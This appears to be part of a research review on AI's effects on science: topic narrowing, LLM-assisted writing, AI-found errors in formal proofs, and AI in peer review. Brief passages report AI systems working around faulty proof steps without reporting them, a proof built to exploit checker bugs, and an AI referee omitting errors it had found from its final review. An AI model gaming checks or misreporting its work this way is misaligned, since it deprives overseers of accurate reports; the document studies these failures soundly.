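knowledge extent = the largest distance from any of the n papers to the centre

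They did the same with 1,000 non-AI papers, repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, and compared the medians. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one is more likely to include an unusual paper.

If each paper had two numbers instead of 768, it would be a point on a map. Suppose four papers lie 5 kilometres north, south, east and west of a town square. Their centre is the square, and their knowledge extent is 5. If the northern and southern papers move to within 1 kilometre of the square, the four points enclose a fifth of the original area, but the extent is still 5 because it depends only on the farthest paper. If all four papers instead move to 4.8 kilometres from the square, the extent falls by 4%, although they enclose nearly as much area as they did at first.

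A 4.63% smaller knowledge extent therefore means a shorter distance to the most unusual paper, not 4.63% fewer topics. A few outliers can't explain the whole difference, because the researchers also found that AI papers had lower entropy in every discipline, meaning they were spread less evenly over topics.

Follow-on engagement is the number of citations among the papers that cite an original paper, divided by the greatest number possible. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so if the later paper cites the earlier one in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Low engagement could hinder error correction, because groups that build on the same claim without reading one another's work may not learn that one of them failed to reproduce it.

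However, the formula tends to give lower values to highly cited papers. If each citing paper cites two of the others on average, engagement is 40% for a paper with 11 citations (22 of 55 pairs) but only 20% for one with 21 citations (42 of 210 pairs). AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the study's methods section does not mention adjusting for this. Some or all of the 22% gap could therefore result from the formula. The papers that cite an AI paper also cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper, which could also contribute to the gap because researchers in distant fields have less reason to cite one another.

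### Whether AI caused the narrowing

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, which doesn't show how science as a whole would differ without AI. A random sample of 1,000 papers from their collection would contain only seven or eight AI papers, and removing them would hardly change the sample's knowledge extent. AI could narrow science as a whole only by drawing many scientists away from other topics, and this comparison can't show whether it has done so.

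But the 0.75% is an average over 45 years, and the current share is higher. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) looked at works whose abstracts mention a research method. By 2024, AI was among the methods in 3.8% of these works in the health sciences, 4.4% in the life sciences and 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering. Any effect on science as a whole could therefore be much larger now.

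Papers that share a method will usually cover less ground than papers in general. Physics papers based on telescope observations are less varied than the rest of physics, but that doesn't mean telescopes narrowed physics. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers from the same years that share another common technique. The years matter because AI papers are mostly recent, while the comparison papers are spread more evenly over a period in which research topics changed a great deal. The methods section describes balancing the samples by discipline and size, but not by year.

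According to a summary by the University of Chicago, where one of the authors works, the narrowing happens because scientists who use AI move to areas with abundant data. In the study, AI papers were more common in such areas, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. The explanation is plausible because most AI methods need data to learn from, but the records would look much the same if scientists who already worked in data-rich areas were the first to adopt AI.

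Scientists also choose whether to use AI, which makes their careers harder to compare. The career analysis counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist, so prolific authors have more chances to qualify. If each paper had a 0.75% chance of involving AI, about 7% of scientists with ten papers would qualify, but 53% of those with 100 would. If the output comparison uses the same definition, AI scientists would look more productive even if AI had no effect.

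Hao and colleagues tried to account for self-selection by comparing scientists with similar early careers. They also repeated the analysis for researchers who had published continuously for several years. AI users' advantage remained, and the researchers infer that AI itself contributes to it. These checks make it less likely that AI users simply started out ahead, but later joining a large, well-funded laboratory could have made a scientist both more productive and more likely to adopt AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

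Most of the evidence also concerns older technology. The most common methods in the AI papers include support vector machines, convolutional neural networks and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. The researchers date the generative AI era from 2023 and found similar patterns since then, but they describe that analysis as preliminary. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when thousands of scientists ask the same chatbot what to work on.

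### Concentration, retractions and novelty

Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar concentration in a much larger collection of 227 million works from 46 fields. They used an LLM to identify the methods described in each abstract and classify whether any of them was AI, so that works merely discussing AI would not count. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of works was about 20 percentage points higher among AI works than among other works. These raw percentages don't adjust for AI works being more recent.

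The same researchers tested how often abstracts omit AI use. In about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, the LLM detected AI methods in 7.6% from the full text, but in only 2.1% from the abstract. Many of the papers that Hao and colleagues classed as non-AI therefore probably used AI too. Such misclassification would normally hide a difference between the two groups rather than create one. But authors who mention AI in the abstract may consider it their paper's main appeal, and those papers could be unusually alike.

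Retraction rates bear more directly on error correction. AI works had higher rates than other works in every field of the social sciences and humanities and in almost every health field. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI works and 0.44 of every 1,000 other works. The largest gap, 12.3 per 1,000, was in education. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI works had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields.

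Castro-Torres and colleagues report that the gap is largest in fields that use AI but don't develop it. Perhaps authors and referees in those fields know the methods less well and miss more mistakes. But a retraction requires someone to notice the problem, so a high rate can also mean closer scrutiny. The researchers adjusted for publication type, period and language, but not for journal, so one publisher withdrawing a large batch of fraudulent papers could produce a wide gap in a small field.

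AI papers could also be individually original even if they are narrow as a group. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared about 698,000 AI publications with 430,000 others. They measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of cited journals was and by whether the paper introduced a phrase that later papers reused. After adjusting for field, year and other differences, they found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations and 5.0 points more likely to introduce such a phrase.

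Papers that applied an existing AI model as a tool had a larger advantage in unusual combinations than papers that adapted a model to a problem (19.1 points compared with 12.0), but a smaller advantage in new phrases (2.3 points compared with 10.2).

The advantage in combinations may partly result from the use of AI itself. A biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite computer science as well as biology, which few biologists do. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that nearly 75% of AI works cited computer science, compared with under 30% of other works, but that the two groups cited other outside fields about equally often. If thousands of biologists add the same neural network to their work, each paper may count as novel while the papers as a group remain narrow. New phrases are better evidence of new ideas, and works that used AI only as a tool had just a small advantage in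 new phrases.

### Scientists who write with AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studies what happens when scientists start writing with an LLM. It uses 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most sciences.

To detect LLM use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They classified a later abstract as probably LLM-assisted if it contained many of the words GPT-3.5 favoured. They treated authors as adopters from their first such abstract onward, then compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

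Suppose an adopter goes from 2.0 papers a year to 3.0, while similar non-adopters go from 2.0 to 2.2. The adopter's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.1, so the estimated effect is an increase of about 36% (1.5/1.1). This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between people, such as talent, and of any change that affects everyone, such as a pandemic.

The actual increases were 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Across groups of authors, they ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This makes sense if LLMs most help authors who find writing in English hardest.

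The method can't remove changes that affect only the adopters. This matters because the detector can identify an adopter only when that person posts a paper, so it is more likely to identify scientists entering a productive period, just as their output rises. The detector also misses people who heavily edit the LLM's text, and it can't tell which co-author used the LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have shown causation. They still found an increase when they changed the detection method and threshold, although its size varied.

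More papers mean more work for referees, who also seem to have lost complex writing as a quick sign of quality. The researchers measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without an LLM, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR's 2024 conference showed the same reversal.

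Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and the newest preprints had little time to get published. But two very different sources agree, which is good evidence that polished writing is no longer a sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make it harder for an unknown scientist to challenge a famous one.

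Adopters also changed what they cited. Their references were on average 0.379 years younger and 2.34% less cited than otherwise expected, and adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books. The first two changes are probably related, because younger papers have had less time to be cited.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, also found a wider range among scientists who write with AI. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Scientists whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing worked in more fields than similar colleagues. They had already done so before 2023, but the gap then widened. Adventurous scientists may be quicker to try new tools, so the widening is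 better evidence of an effect than the gap. Something else could still have caused both.

### Whether science as a whole has changed

If LLMs had already changed the range of science dramatically, the change should be visible in the literature as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for breaks in trends after 2022 in 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured topic diversity as the average difference in words and technical terms across many pairs of papers. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before LLMs and has slowed slightly since 2021.

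Biomedical papers at first seemed to become much more alike after 2022. Most of the change came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions, which more journals had begun to include. When researchers removed 105 such phrases, the trend came much closer to those in physics and mathematics. Other text-based measures of diversity could mislead in the same way if nobody checks which words are responsible for a change.

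Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, studied about 26,000 papers from eight fields and found that their text increasingly resembled that of earlier papers. They compared each paper with a fixed number of papers from the previous five years, so that growth in the literature could not produce extra matches. From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text closely resembled a passage in an earlier paper. By 2025 the average was 1.34%, and a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage.

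The two results are compatible. Two random papers have so little in common that adding one familiar passage to some papers hardly changes the average difference between pairs. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so LLMs can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel think LLMs may have accelerated it, but don't claim to have established the cause.

They also used an LLM to identify matching passages that made essentially the same scientific claim. It found 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. Independent tests of the same claim can help scientists correct errors, but only if someone connects them. Only 5.3% of all the pairs of papers with matching passages had a detectable citation link.

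Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, examined the range of topics within each of about 48,000 articles from six fields. The topics within a paper have been moving closer together since 2010, while the works it cites have stayed about as varied or become slightly more so. These trends showed no systematic break after 2022, and recent changes did not clearly differ between subfields that had used a lot of AI before 2019 and those that had used little. The sample of references was fairly small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of AI on how varied they are.

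### How much the definition of AI use explains

Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, argue that AI methods may expand what researchers can discover, while AI help with writing and framing may make familiar ideas easier to repeat. This is nearly the reverse of what one might conclude from the two best-known studies, which is that AI narrows science as a research method and broadens it as a writing aid.

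Among 13,847 articles from information systems journals, those from countries where English is not the main language had been more novel than those from English-speaking countries, but the difference shrank after 2022. The researchers' evidence is limited because they did not observe who used an LLM. They also scored novelty relative to other articles from the same year, so they could not tell whether novelty fell overall.

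Narrowing and broadening can also appear together under a single definition. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics, which applies computing to medicine. The LLM-assisted papers each covered fewer topics and were closer to the centre of those topics, but they cited more works, from a wider range of topics.

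The disagreement between studies therefore seems to depend at least as much on what they measure as on how they define AI use. Studies of references mostly find that references are becoming more varied, while studies of papers' own topics more often find narrowing or no change. Nee and colleagues' results suggest that these trends were under way before LLMs. Zheng and colleagues found broadening in the papers themselves, but they tracked individual scientists, who can publish in several fields while keeping each paper narrow. Comparing the knowledge extent of LLM-assisted papers with that of other papers from the same fields and years would separate the effect of how AI use is defined from the effect of what is measured.

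### Why adopters cite widely when models favour famous papers

The citation records seem to contradict the experiments in which models chose references. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, six models filled in missing citations and picked older and more popular papers than the human authors had. The experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues conflicts less with the records, because its models could not see which papers were famous.

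One explanation is that adopters mostly chose their own references. Kusumegi and colleagues detected LLM use from the writing in abstracts, which doesn't show whether an LLM also chose the citations. If a model chose one in ten of an adopter's references, and its choices had four times as many citations as the adopter's own, as some models' supporting citations did in the experiment, the typical citation count of the references would rise by about 15% (4 to the power of 0.1 is 1.15). It actually fell by 2.34%. Unless something else offset the effect, adopters can't have taken many references straight from a model's memory.

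Search tools could explain why the figure fell instead of staying the same, because a system that searches for papers on a specific question can find obscure ones that a model would not produce from its training alone. Kusumegi and colleagues had data on 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including whether readers came from Bing or Google. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, readers from Bing began to open newer and less cited papers, and opened books 26.3% more often, compared with readers from Google. The data don't show which readers used the chatbot, but the timing makes it a likely cause.

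Which suggested references scientists choose to use may also matter. A scientist who asks for ten references may already know the famous ones and add only the two that are new to her, so a list biased towards classics could still broaden her bibliography. But many authors must have accepted at least some references without checking them, because *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that references to non-existent works are spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few.

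Differences between model generations are a weaker explanation. The records end in June 2024, while the experiment included later models such as GPT-5.1. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, which may have led their users to look for sources themselves. But nobody has given both generations the same task under the same conditions, so this remains a guess. Liu and colleagues still found that the models preferred older work when they counted only cited works from before 2024, which all six models could have learned about, so the dates when the models' training ended don't fully explain the preference.

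The records and the experiments also measure different things. Kusumegi and colleagues measured whether each author's references became newer and less cited, not whether different authors' references became more alike. If a search tool recommended the same obscure paper to a hundred scientists, each would seem to be reading more widely, yet they would all depend on the same source. Researchers could test for this by comparing the overlap among adopters' reference lists with the overlap among those of non-adopters working on the same topics.

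## Cases in which AI caught errors or let them through

Individual cases can show that AI catches errors or lets them through, and often how, but not how often. Publicized cases are an even worse guide to frequency, because companies announce the errors their AI systems find in famous work but rarely the ones they miss, and an error that AI let through becomes known only if someone catches it later. Cases are more useful for showing which kinds of error AI can find and how people confirmed them. Mathematics offers the clearest examples, because a computer can check a proof.

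### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians usually leave for a trained reader to fill in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice this takes software, and the most popular program among mathematicians is Lean.

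Suppose someone wants to prove formally that 2 + 2 = 4. Let S(n) be the number after n, so that 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(2)). Addition has two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The second rule turns 2 + S(S(0)) into S(2 + S(0)), and using it again gives S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule turns this into S(S(2)), which is 4. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of the rules. No series of such steps leads from 2 + 2 to 5, so nobody can write a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

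In Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel does this checking. It examines the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor wrote it or an AI system found it by guessing. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so a simple program can check the work of a very capable AI.

Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

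### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem classifies them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long and spread across more than 500 articles.

In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the theorem's proof into Lean. This took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But 34 deviations from the published work, about one for every 440 pages, were more noteworthy.

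The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. According to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026), a claim in Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, although the old proof was wrong.

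This is strong evidence that AI can expose an error that specialists overlooked for 40 years. It also shows how slowly people had been correcting this literature. Mathematicians declared the classification complete in 1983 but didn't fill another gap until 2004, in a work of more than 1,200 pages.

A separate project also found mostly small errors. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize four theorems that lead up to the classification, working from 1,037 pages. The AI found wrong signs and subscripts, and two classic works whose definitions conflicted. Neither project shows how common errors are in ordinary mathematics, since few proofs are nearly as long or depend on so many authors.

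### What the checker leaves to people

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that a statement has a valid proof, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless translation allows a = b = c = 0, which makes the translated statement false.

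People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A translation that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, since the proof would still pass the check. Buzzard says that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to Axiom's statement of the classification, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof rules out many mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, but a definition that let in too many groups could still go unnoticed.

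Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes its formal statement, but it does not show that the written argument is correct. An AI system that only has to satisfy the kernel can work around a faulty step without reporting it. Formalization therefore corrects the literature only if someone also reports the faults, as Axiom has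 promised to do in a public list of errata.

### When the checker itself was wrong

The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a different bug in each program. The nanoda developers had already fixed theirs, but the version that accepted the proof was a week out of date. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

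De Moura, Lean's creator, takes the episode as support for using several checkers, since getting the proof past both programs took two separate bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less convinced, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. But this proof was built to get past both programs, and an accidental error would be much less likely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once.

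A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Checkers with a common origin can miss the same errors, just as AI referees can. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one that AI wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Breitner, who supervised that work, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

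### When the answer key was wrong

In physics, AI has exposed errors by disagreeing with experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems that specialists supplied with solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. The researchers converted the answers to numbers or other results that an AI could not easily guess.

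OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers to those problems all matched the experts' corrected solutions.

Astra had worked out its own answers without reviewing those solutions, and people looked for mistakes where the two disagreed. This method works well when two calculations are independent and should give the same number. It can't reveal an error that both share, because nobody has reason to recheck matching answers. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes such shared errors more likely.

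The test shows that mistakes in the answer key can make a good AI look worse than it is. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also found faulty evaluations when experts regraded leading physics tests. But Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition. They also don't say how many of the experts' solutions were wrong, so the case gives no error rate for theoretical physicists.

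### Scanning published papers

In 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. They looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the mistakes were minor.

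The checker found an average of 5.9 apparent mistakes per paper at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Authors may have become more careless, or papers may contain more mathematics and tables. At the 2025 rate, a conference with 5,000 papers would have 29,500 alerts to deal with, about 5,000 of them false. The study can't show how many mistakes the checker missed.

Formalization is a stricter kind of scan, because a computer can confirm that the repaired argument works. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of many published papers. Zeilberger (2026) reported that the process had found a faulty step in one of his proofs, along with an easy fix. He thinks the referees probably read the passage too quickly because they believed the result, which was correct.

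### Errors that nobody looked up

Invented references are among the easiest errors to check, yet they have reached the proceedings of major conferences. In January 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported finding at least 100 in just over 50 accepted NeurIPS papers, about 1.1% of the 4,841 it had scanned. Yusuke Sakai and colleagues examined papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that nearly 300 papers, most of them from 2025, had at least one apparently invented reference.

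The organisers of NeurIPS replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is true, but such a reference suggests that the authors didn't read everything they cited, and it shows how little of a bibliography referees check. Suppose a paper has 40 references, one of them invented, and each of three referees looks up five at random. The chance that at least one referee looks up the invented reference is 33%, whereas a program could look up all 40 in seconds. People still need to resolve doubtful matches, but the main obstacle was that nobody had made such checks routine.

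A journal can also ignore an error that a referee has caught. In February 2024 *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article with AI-generated figures, one of which had meaningless labels and showed a rat with grossly oversized genitals. Readers mocked the article online, and the journal retracted it within days. According to the publisher, a referee had objected to the figures, and the journal published the article even though the authors had not responded.

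More capable AI can make mistakes that are harder to spot. By mid-November 2026, three of the papers in OpenAI's October release had been retracted over a sign error, according to Xena. None of the three came with Lean code, as one would expect if formal checking works. But OpenAI may have formalized the easier results first, and three retractions among roughly 400 unformalized papers are too few for a reliable comparison with the formalized ones.

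### Correct proofs and human understanding

Some mathematicians worry that AI will give them correct results they don't understand. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including himself. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

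第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarises the signatories' reasoning. A solution to a famous problem used to mean that someone had found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. Companies that rush out solutions leave little time for that process or for crediting earlier work. Students may also lose problems that would have taught them to do research. One signatory, Stanislav Smirnov, told *China Newsweek* that using AI on mathematics is like using an excavator at an archaeological dig, because it is faster but may destroy what people came to find.

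Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for one person to absorb. He says it is not necessarily bad if it takes a community to interpret an AI's proof.

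The classification supports both sides. A false step stood for 40 years despite human understanding, and AI helped to find it. But Axiom repaired the proof with help from people who knew the subject deeply, and only such people can judge whether thousands of lines of definitions describe the right groups. If fewer mathematicians acquire that knowledge, the kernel will still catch invalid steps, but people may not notice when a valid proof is about the wrong objects. The declaration offers no evidence that this is already happening, and AI could also help people understand proofs by explaining them.

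### Where checks are slow

In these cases, AI helped most when someone could confirm an error easily and without relying on the AI. Lean's kernel could check Axiom's proof, and the physicists could redo their calculations. Errors are harder to confirm in clinical medicine, where finding out whether a treatment works can take years.

Before 2002, many doctors believed that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. Large studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones, but those women also tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. Some careful readers raised this objection from the papers alone, but settling it took a randomized trial of 16,608 women, the Women's Health Initiative. The researchers stopped the trial of combined hormones after an average of 5.2 years, having found more heart disease among the women who took them.

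An AI system might have raised the objection sooner, found mistakes in the studies' statistics, or helped design the trial. But it could not have determined the result without data from patients, and the earlier papers' conclusion would have been wrong even if their arithmetic had been perfect.

The social sciences fall in between. When the data are available, AI agents can reanalyse a study cheaply, as they did for Gao and Xiao. But researchers usually need new data to find out whether the result holds in another country, or whether a survey question measures what they think it does.

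How hard an error is to check therefore depends more on the kind of error than on the field. A computer can confirm some errors in medical papers in seconds, while only an expert can judge some definitions in mathematics. If AI mainly removes the errors that are easy to confirm, published papers will look more reliable even where their main conclusions are no better tested, and readers who take few visible errors as a sign of a sound result will trust some papers too much.

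## Proposals for refereeing and publication decisions

A journal that uses AI to criticise papers has to decide who sees the criticisms, when, and how much they count towards acceptance. Proposals range from the most cautious, which show the criticisms only to authors, to the boldest, which make them the main evidence an editor reads.

### AI criticism before submission

Authors can ask an AI system to criticise a draft before they submit it, which saves referees from reporting errors a machine could have found. The evidence for this use is fairly good, because King and Worthington tested reviews meant to help an author improve a draft. In a survey by Lemberger and colleagues, researchers who had compared AI reviews with human ones overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check papers before submission over using it to replace referees.

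Turner would leave the decision to publish with an accountable editor, because deciding whether a paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read. He recounts that Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, showed Claude a paper he had already submitted to another journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier.

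Checking a paper for errors with AI is cheap. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, for 30 cents a paper. The commercial tool Refine.ink found 57 for about $50 a paper, but it also found the most errors that no other system caught.

The main danger is that authors will get rid of a criticism without fixing the problem. An author could delete the sentence that prompted it, and AI is bad at noticing what is missing. Every AI system missed the same seven of the errors Litvak introduced, and these were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Journals could ask for the first AI review as well as the last, so that the editor can see how the author dealt with each criticism. Authors could still run private checks beforehand, so editors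 would need the data and analysis code for the most important claims.

### An AI report beside the human ones

A journal can also commission its own AI report and add it to the human ones, as AAAI did. This can help catch errors in equations, tables and appendices, which few referees have time to check. AAAI sensibly labelled its reports and left out scores and recommendations. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes six OpenAI models that strongly emphasised benevolence and tolerance of others' views, which may help explain why four of them accepted nearly every paper.

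UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends limiting AI reports to tasks that the journal can validate, giving authors a right to respond, and leaving final judgements to people. It also recommends that journals run pilots to measure how AI affects novel or risky work. This matters for error correction because a paper that contradicts an accepted result can easily look risky.

The reports cost little to generate, but someone has to read them. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were right.

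Shorter reports can lose important points. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested an AI referee on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. The referee found 27% of the errors, more than any other system tested. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. AAAI's system also dropped errors it had found. Editors should therefore be able to search the log, even if authors receive only a summary.

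Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. A more serious concern is that referees may check a paper less carefully if they know an AI has already checked it. AAAI's pilot had no comparison group, so it could not show whether this happened. A journal could find out by telling only a random half of its referees that an AI report exists.

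### Replacing most human reports

King and Worthington sketch a system that would need far fewer human referees. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would revise their papers in response to the AI's criticisms, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would read these alongside a second AI review, produced with a private prompt, and would still make the decision, calling in human referees only for hard cases.

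Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say an automated peer review system must preserve the variety of expert opinion and must not let authors easily raise their scores without improving the science. The AI systems in their experiments met neither condition. Baumann and colleagues do accept AI help with tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding formatting errors or invented references.

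They reject human inconsistency as a reason to automate, because AI systems tend to make the same errors as one another. They also don't think that expected progress justifies using systems that fail today. Even if a system avoided both problems, it would still be unclear who is responsible for a bad decision.

Neither side has shown which arrangement would let fewer errors into print, because neither measured how many flaws would get past every one of a paper's referees. For now, the case for keeping human reports is stronger for decisions about whether to accept a paper, because without them a flaw that AI systems generally overlook would probably go unnoticed.

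A related weakness of the plan to use people for hard cases is that someone has to recognise which cases are hard. If the AI reviews of a paper are all favourable, it will look easy, as the arsenic-life paper did when all three referees praised it. The journal could guard against this by sending a random sample of apparently easy papers to specialists. If 10% of those papers had a serious flaw that the AI reviews missed, and specialists caught half of those flaws, a sample of 100 would be expected to reveal about five. That would be enough to show there was a problem, but too few to estimate precisely how often the AI reviews miss serious flaws.

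The private prompt is meant to stop authors from writing for the AI referee. But cosmetic rewriting raised scores from several models, so text that raises the public reviewer's score may well raise the private one's too. Secrecy also conflicts with Baumann and colleagues' demand that organisers publish their prompts, model versions and other details so that outsiders can audit the system. As a compromise, the journal could show the prompt to independent auditors at once and publish it when switching to a new one.

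Relying on human referees has drawbacks too. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) reports that one machine-learning journal now receives 500 submissions in 19 days, when it used to take about 60. Overloaded referees make noisier decisions, which encourages authors to submit weak papers and hope to get lucky. If journals reject AI referee reports, they will need another way to reduce the load, such as the limit on submissions per author that this journal has adopted.

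### Keeping judgements independent

Even if AI replaces no human referees, seeing an AI report can make their own reports more alike. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence from other kinds of work that people change what they produce after seeing AI output. A simple safeguard is to have each referee submit a report before seeing the AI's. Referees could then revise their reports, and the journal would keep both versions.

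Having referees write a first report before they see the AI's takes some extra time, but it lets the editor see what they thought independently. It also lets the journal measure how often the AI's report changes referees' minds, and whether the changes are improvements. It can't stop a referee from privately asking the same model first, and many reviewers at ICML used AI despite agreeing not to. But keeping the first versions would at least let the journal check whether human reports were growing more like the AI's.

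EMNLP, a language-processing conference, separates the two more strictly in a 2026 trial. Only authors see the AI reviews, and only after they have finished answering their human referees. This protects the decision from the AI's mistakes, but it also means that the AI reviews can't be used to correct errors made by the referees.

If a journal wants several AI reports, it should use different models. Litvak found no additional errors by running the same model three times, but pooling all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93. The systems still missed some of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the best four alone would have missed only one or two, yet all the systems together missed seven.

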